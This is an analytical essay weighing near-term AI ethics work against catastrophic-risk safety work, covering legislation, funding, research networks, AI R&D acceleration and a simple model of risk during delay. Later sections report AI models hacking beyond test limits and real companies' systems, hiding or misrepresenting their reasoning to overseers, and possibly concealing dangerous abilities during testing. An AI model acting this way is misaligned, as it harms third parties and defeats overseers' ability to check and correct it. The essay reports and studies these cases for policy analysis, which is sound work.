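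The sponsors then revised the bill in a way that divided their critics. The new version, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, overrides state laws only on the catastrophic risks it regulates, and leaves states free to legislate on privacy, child safety and consumer protection. That satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft. Lori Trahan's office publicised the group's support in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. ARI was less enthusiastic. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that state laws would lose their force immediately and permanently, while the private auditors meant to check developers' safety would take years to set up. It also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

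A group that cares only about present harms could accept this exchange, because the laws it gives up are ones like SB 53. But most of the organisations stayed together. In September 2026, 20 of them wrote to Senate leaders through ARI (2026) to ask for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and the right of states to go further than Congress. Public Knowledge, Public Citizen and Consumer Reports signed alongside the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. MIRI's Malo Bourgon signed as an individual. The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

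Consumer groups endorsed that sentence, which gives some support to Critch's hope that people who demand accountability for ordinary products will come to demand it for dangerous ones. But the letter followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and those break-ins may have persuaded the groups more than years of work on consumer protection did.

So far, the alliance has agreed mainly that Congress should leave state laws alone. Loi and colleagues think that genuine dialogue is impossible while one side's calculations always rank extinction above present injustice. The American groups have avoided this problem because keeping state laws serves both sides, but they may not be able to avoid it for long. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard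 could follow. Negotiators would then have to decide which state laws to trade for it and how to split a new regulator's budget between lending models and loss of control.

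## Whether the two research fields help or hinder each other

Near-term ethics work could increase catastrophic risk if it uses up effort that would otherwise have gone into preventing it. An inspector who spends a week on lending models cannot spend the same week on loss of control, and public attention, research careers and donations may be limited in the same way. But concern about near-term harms can also lead people to take catastrophic risk more seriously. For example, someone who learns that a chatbot has lied to a customer may find it easier to believe that a stronger system could do worse.

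### The accusation of distraction

People who work on present harms usually make the accusation that one field hinders the other. *AI and the falling sky* argues that talk of extinction draws headlines away from threats AI already poses, and that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates on ethics. It still holds that extinction should be taken seriously alongside those threats. Roytburg and Miller say the critics fear "deferred justice", in which the people AI harms today must wait until a speculative danger has been dealt with.

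*Big bang, low bar* makes the opposite complaint. It replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today", and describes critics who take this view as wanting to push the question of extinction aside. If they succeeded, catastrophic risk might rise, whereas too much talk of extinction would mainly hurt the victims of present systems.

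Critch thought that both groups faced "the same enemy", computer scientists' reluctance to discuss bad outcomes. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he guessed that at least 30% of the researchers you might meet at NeurIPS in 2020 either thought anything could happen or expected machines to replace humanity. Six years earlier, he thought, almost nobody had taken the risk seriously. He added that he was judging only from people polite enough to discuss it with him. The change came as discussion of bias was growing, which fits his argument, but AI was also improving quickly, which could also explain the change.

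### What reading about extinction does to people

The most direct test is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about extinction, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between these groups. A control group read nothing. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings.

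| Rating | February 2024: 3,000 Americans | May 2024: 3,000 Americans and Britons | June 2024: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

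Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some results would appear significant by luck. After the correction, only the two increases in the top row and the +0.18 were statistically significant. The best evidence of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harm. It narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, and the larger experiment a month later did not reproduce it.

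*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is a firmer conclusion than the experiments support. Participants rated each kind of harm separately, so they could call all of them serious, whereas a news editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. They also read only a few headlines, once, so the experiments did not test the effect of years of news coverage. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi's hypothesis also concerned only distraction from present harms, not distraction from extinction.

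In another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts had to choose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralised power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied with the loss of a shared sense of reality at 21.6%. The risks near the top of the list included both present harms and catastrophic ones.

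Discussing present harms might even be a better way to interest the public in AI regulation than warning about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that talk of extinction has not led to lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. The researchers come from advocacy groups, which need messages that work, and this may have influenced their findings. Greater concern about AI also may not lead to support for limits on dangerous models, because people worried about their jobs may demand retraining schemes instead.

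### Institutions and donors

Unlike survey participants, who can rate every harm highly, governments have to prioritise. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias, which other programmes in his department would handle. In a statement published by UK Parliament, he also said that the new name reflected the priorities the institute had always had.

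The government was choosing security over fairness more than it was choosing future risks over present harms, since the institute's new priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as chemical weapons.

The two fields get most of their money from different donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, gave about $400 million to the field in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026. *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) reports that ten foundations have promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, to an initiative called Humanity AI. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first recipients, which include the AI Now Institute and other groups that work on present harms. None of the ten foundations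 appears among the bulletin's safety funders, so grants for work on workers' rights have probably not come out of the budget for preventing extinction.

Total funding may also grow. The Next Web reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. It warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' market value. That would be as much of a problem for a group studying biased lending as for one studying loss of control of AI.

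The ethics field has not run out of researchers either. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports that leading conferences accepted 1,278 papers on responsible AI in 2024, up from 992 in 2023, and that the number had risen every year since 2019. The field may still be losing people it would otherwise have attracted, but a count of papers doesn't measure how many.

### Who writes papers with whom

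Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Each paper's score was the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match, for example, would score 0.75 and count as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. The researchers scored each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

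The choice of keywords could bias the result in either direction. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers about the same opaque model may land in different fields because they use different words, which makes the divide look wider. But the safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", and these words appear in many fairness papers, so the divide looks narrower. In a trial on 225 papers sorted by hand, the false-positive rate was 41% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined the field of each remaining paper.

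Another problem is that the authors' labels depend on their collaborations. If a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher write a paper together, its keywords count towards both of their scores and make the two look more alike. Someone whose papers contain only safety keywords cannot have co-written a paper with someone whose papers contain only ethics keywords, because the joint paper would have changed at least one of their scores. Every link between the fields must therefore involve a mixed author. Mixed authors make up 51% of the 4,564 authors analysed, so the 83.1% depends heavily on how Roytburg and Miller classified them. Some of the divide is probably real, since so few papers use both vocabularies, but its size is uncertain.

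Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, though their detailed figures are for authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaborators linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so the whole network depends on a few prolific people, not just the links between safety and ethics.

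The distance between the fields is also modest. Chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

Results could pass between the two fields even if their researchers never wrote papers together. An engineer can use a published method without meeting its inventor, as happened when machine unlearning, first used for privacy, was applied to removing dangerous knowledge from models. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured direct collaboration and not intellectual influence. Measuring influence would require tracing citations or the use of particular methods.

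### Why researchers stay apart

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them, mainly to learn why so few researchers in these fields run studies with human participants. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than those in governance or the social sciences. But interviewees described the two fields' goals as aligned, and researchers from different disciplines largely agreed on the seriousness of four example risks, including human extinction.

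Interviewees described more practical obstacles. One researcher had planned a $300,000 study of how people work with AI but lost the grant. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at less than $1,000. Young researchers who need publications therefore have a reason to choose computational papers, whatever they think about fairness. Some participants also said their supervisors discouraged work with human subjects.

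Bo and colleagues recruited most participants through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the fields together. People who think the other field is a waste of time were less likely to be there, so the study probably overstates the agreement about goals. The complaints are harder to dismiss because they come from people who wanted the collaboration to work. One participant said that "the safety groups have money and presence" at the conference, and another said that the conference's attempts to connect the fields had not quite succeeded that year.

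### Shared subjects, separate methods

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, which they took from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can explain, results that nobody can reproduce and weak governance. But they often approach these subjects differently. On governance, ethics papers are mostly about who should be liable for harm, while safety papers focus more on whether a system is technically reliable.

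The two fields shared little work on other subjects. Racial disparities, facial recognition and ways for people to challenge automated decisions appeared almost entirely in ethics papers. Almost all the papers on colluding AI agents, self-improving systems, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer were safety papers. Only safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk.

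Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of papers as "disengagement", and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper could get the same score because the other field was irrelevant to its topic. A paper on errors in facial recognition, for example, has little reason to discuss deceptive AI. Open hostility was rare, at least in research papers, with 32 rejecting the other field's approach and 59 making a serious attempt to combine the two.

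Those 59 papers show why shared subjects do not prove that one field can use the other's results. About a third dealt with moral reasoning, for example by asking whose values a safety method should build into a model. None dealt with making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. The papers that combine the fields therefore mostly cover values and governance, and omit much of the engineering that one field might borrow from the other. Combining methods can also cause problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that techniques for reducing toxic language had made models more biased against marginalised groups, and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) likewise reports that safety, fairness and privacy can conflict.

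The two fields overlapped least on how individually safe AI systems could fail together, for instance by colluding or sharing the same fault. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that addressed this subject and engaged with both fields. Such failures are among the multi-stakeholder problems that worried Critch most.

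## Whether catastrophic harm could come before the work matures

Better collaboration between the two fields would not help if a catastrophe came first. Critch attached this condition to his own forecast, warning in the Future of Life Institute interview that humanity might destroy itself "even before then". How much a delay matters depends on how the yearly risk changes while the work is unfinished.

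### A simple model of delay

Suppose the work matures after *n* years, meaning that companies use its methods and regulators enforce its rules, and that the yearly chance of catastrophe then drops. If the chance in year *t* is *h*ₜ, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the work matures is

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ).

The table compares a world where the yearly chance of catastrophic harm stays at 1% with one where it starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody can measure the real ones.

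| Years until the work matures | Constant 1% a year | 0.1% at first, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 6% | 6% |
| 8 | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 72% |

With a constant risk, each year of delay adds about one percentage point. With a doubling risk, a delay from year four to year five adds 1.6 points, and a delay from year nine to year ten adds 29. Delay therefore adds the most risk when risk rises with capability, and most of the increase comes in the later years. Over the first five years, catastrophe is less likely under the doubling risk than under the constant one, so people could not tell from a good record over that period which kind of risk they faced.

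Some dangers grow with capability, as Moonshot found when its model became better at hacking without being specially trained for it. Defences can improve too, so a steady doubling is only a guess.

The model also uses a single date for maturity, whereas some of the EU's rules already apply and others start in 2027 or 2028. Mature work might also reduce the risk only partly. If it halved the yearly chance from the fifth year onwards, the ten-year total in the doubling case would fall from 72% to 43%, which is much lower but still very high.

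### How fast AI is improving

The EU's expert group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, and the hiring-software rules that grew out of them start to apply in December 2027, eight years and eight months later. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will have grown about 30,000-fold over the same period.

The pace may have increased since. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth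 in training computation did not explain it. Lorica (2026) summarises the evidence in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

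A doubling of overall progress implies that researchers have sped up far more than twofold, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She describes capability as depending on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and in her simple model the labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

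By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration in Google DeepMind's work, although AI wrote most of Google's production code. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

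Both statements can be true if AI's help has kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The company also had a different reason to emphasise each point, since a safety report should reassure regulators and an interview may impress customers. The evidence for acceleration is strongest at one company and for tasks with clear right answers.

The effect on the timing model could still be large. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and faster progress made it double every six months, quadrupling each year, the chance of catastrophe within four years would rise from 1.5% to more than 8%.

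### What forecasters now expect

Cotra also made the 2020 forecast that put transformative AI about 30 years away. In the subtitle of her November 2026 post, she writes that a "naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year" if the acceleration compounds. She presents this as an extension of the trend rather than a prediction, but she does think METR's findings point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

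Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that many readers considered extreme. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

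These forecasts are not independent, because they rely on the same data from one company. Extending a curve also requires assuming that nothing will interrupt the trend. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. The futurist Ramez Naam set out a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), published about six weeks before METR's report.

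Catastrophe could come before superintelligence, after it or never, so a forecast of one is not a forecast of the other. In his 2020 interview, Critch used the term "prepotent" for AI that transforms the world in a way people cannot stop. He described factories that build more factories and defend themselves, and a system so persuasive that it wins public office and keeps its opponents from uniting. Neither would need to be generally superintelligent. He wanted people to prepare for the least capable AI that could threaten humanity, which would arrive before the most capable kind.

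Critch allowed roughly ten years for ethics work to mature. If transformative AI was 30 years away, as one forecast had it, that left about 20 years in which the mature work could protect people. If transformative AI comes by 2030, the work won't have those years.

### Why the risk has been low so far

In 2026 METR reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models posed little catastrophic risk. It mostly agreed with the conclusions, but its reason for agreeing will eventually stop applying.

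The first review, published in May, concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low because other evidence showed that the model was not capable enough. It thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that Anthropic was probably right to call the misalignment risk from its models low as of July. Their main reason was again that the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal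 report, so it is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models.

By November, the margin of safety had narrowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

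If limited capability is the main protection against catastrophic harm, the timing model's rising curve is more realistic than its flat one, because each new generation of models removes some of that protection. Alignment, safeguards or outside controls would have to improve as quickly to replace it.

More than two dozen sources told the news site Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the models had proved hard to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for their overseers. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models.

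The sources were anonymous, and nobody knows what share of employees agrees with them. Worried staff may also be more willing to speak to a journalist. But they know the models better than outsiders, and many of them stand to lose money if releases slow down. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

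Most near-term ethics work deals with products that customers use, which is a problem when a company uses a powerful system only for its own research. Such a system has no customers to ask for a bias audit or a model card. Its developer could have an excellent record on fairness and privacy while running an extremely dangerous system internally.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt rules that do not work, but the harm may come before they have firm evidence. The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, and the field changes too fast for annual editions to keep up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming harder.

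### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think a powerful model can exist for years before it changes the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Adoption is only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it. Hospitals and other institutions where mistakes can kill people have further reasons to adopt AI slowly.

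If they are right, fast progress in the laboratory does not raise the yearly risk equally fast. Regulators could watch early uses, learn from failures and build the resilience the two men recommend. This would give near-term ethics work the time it needs, and much of that work would be adapting to each new use.

Some evidence points against slow adoption. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers let AI decide. For example, a bank can pay for a chatbot to summarise its meetings without letting AI make its lending decisions.

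Slow adoption also protects against only some catastrophes. It matters a great deal for gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop needing people, because that can happen only as fast as institutions change. It offers much less protection against a terrorist who needs one capable model or a system that escapes from the company that built it, because neither threat depends on other organizations first changing how they work.

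The same obstacles also slow safety measures. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI system may take just as long to adopt a way of auditing it. More than two years after New York City's law on hiring audits came into force, state auditors found that the city was barely enforcing it.

### Whether a smaller disaster would speed up the work

A less serious accident might come before a catastrophe. If it frightened governments and companies, the work could mature much sooner than present trends suggest.

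The events of summer 2026 offer a small test. Britain's AI Security Institute was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was standard in the institute's tests, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Unreleased OpenAI models had also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

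Institutions responded quickly. By October the British institute had stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", where METR's president spoke about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The European Commission sent the companies questions. So warnings attract attention, but a change to one institute's tests and a hearing are much weaker measures than an enforced rule.

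The speed of the response matters as much as the warning. In the timing model's doubling case, if the work matures in year ten, the chance of catastrophe before then is about 72%. If a warning comes at the end of year four and governments take two years to act, the chance of catastrophe before the work matures falls to about 6%. If they take five years, as the oil industry did to produce its process safety standard after the Texas City explosion, the chance is 43%.

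Nobody can count on a useful warning, either. BP and the refinery's previous owner had eight warnings at Texas City and investigated none. The kind of system MIRI fears would give no warning, and a slow loss of human influence might never produce a shocking event. A warning also directs effort towards the kind of danger it reveals. After a summer of hacking, legislators are more likely to pay for cybersecurity than for research on fairness or on how AI systems affect one another.

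Another objection to relying on disasters is ethical, since an accident large enough to change the law would probably kill or ruin many people. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that governments should prepare for the largest risks well before they materialise, because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They note that the world took decades to confront climate change, and warn that with AI "decades could be too long".

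### Whether AI can speed up the safety work too

If AI makes researchers at Anthropic ten times as productive, it might do the same for people who study fairness, interpretability or alignment. Their work would then mature sooner, and faster AI progress would matter less.

AI systems are well suited to doing some of this work. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of training data, they used a small language model to sort the documents. An AI system can also run thousands of trial loan applications through a lending model, or search a network's internal activity for signs of deception. People can specify each of these tasks precisely and check the result.

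But METR's evidence of acceleration comes mainly from such well-specified tasks, and many important questions in ethics and safety are not well specified. A benchmark can show that a new model is better at mathematics, but it cannot settle which definition of fairness a bank should use, and nobody has a reliable test of whether a very capable system has the right goal. Bengio and colleagues also point out that developers can improve capabilities by using more computing power to train bigger models, but that this does not solve safety problems.

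The work also includes steps that researchers cannot speed up. Suppose it would mature after four years of research and another six in which legislators pass laws, agencies hire inspectors and courts settle disputes. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4, so the whole process is only about 1.6 times as fast. Similarly, in Cotra's calculation, a tenfold speed-up in labour only doubles progress when other things are scarce. AI could help with some of the remaining steps, such as drafting rules or checking companies' documents, but voters and judges would still need time to decide.

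Researchers outside the leading companies may gain less from AI tools. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Those companies also have stronger models than the public has. An alignment team inside a laboratory shares these advantages if its managers give it enough computing power. Most people who study privacy or biased lending are outside these companies and have weaker tools.

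An AI system that writes misleading reasoning for its overseers could also write a misleading safety study, and people would find it hardest to check research they could not have done themselves. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that developers must learn to make AI safe and aligned before they can rely on powerful AI to protect society. AI assistance is therefore most useful early, while people can still check the results, but that is also when the assistants are weakest.

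Companies and funders can partly choose how much of the assistance goes to safety. Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. A company under pressure from rivals has little reason to meet that target alone, and several developers have already dropped their promises to pause alone.

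### Laws that wait for a capability

Governments can do some of the slow work of legislating in advance. Bengio and colleagues recommend laws whose strict requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches a specified capability, and relax if progress slows. Legislators who disagree about timelines could still agree on such a law, since those who expect slow progress would expect the law to impose little burden. If a model then became able to help a novice make a pathogen, the regulator could act at once instead of waiting years for a new law.

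If stricter rules were passed in advance and took effect when tests found a dangerous ability, much of the six years of politics and hiring in the earlier example would happen before the danger arose. Near-term ethics work would also have a clearer role, because agencies could practise on present harms and keep trained inspectors ready for the stricter rules. But the rules would depend on the tests, and would not take effect if a model hid a dangerous ability during testing.
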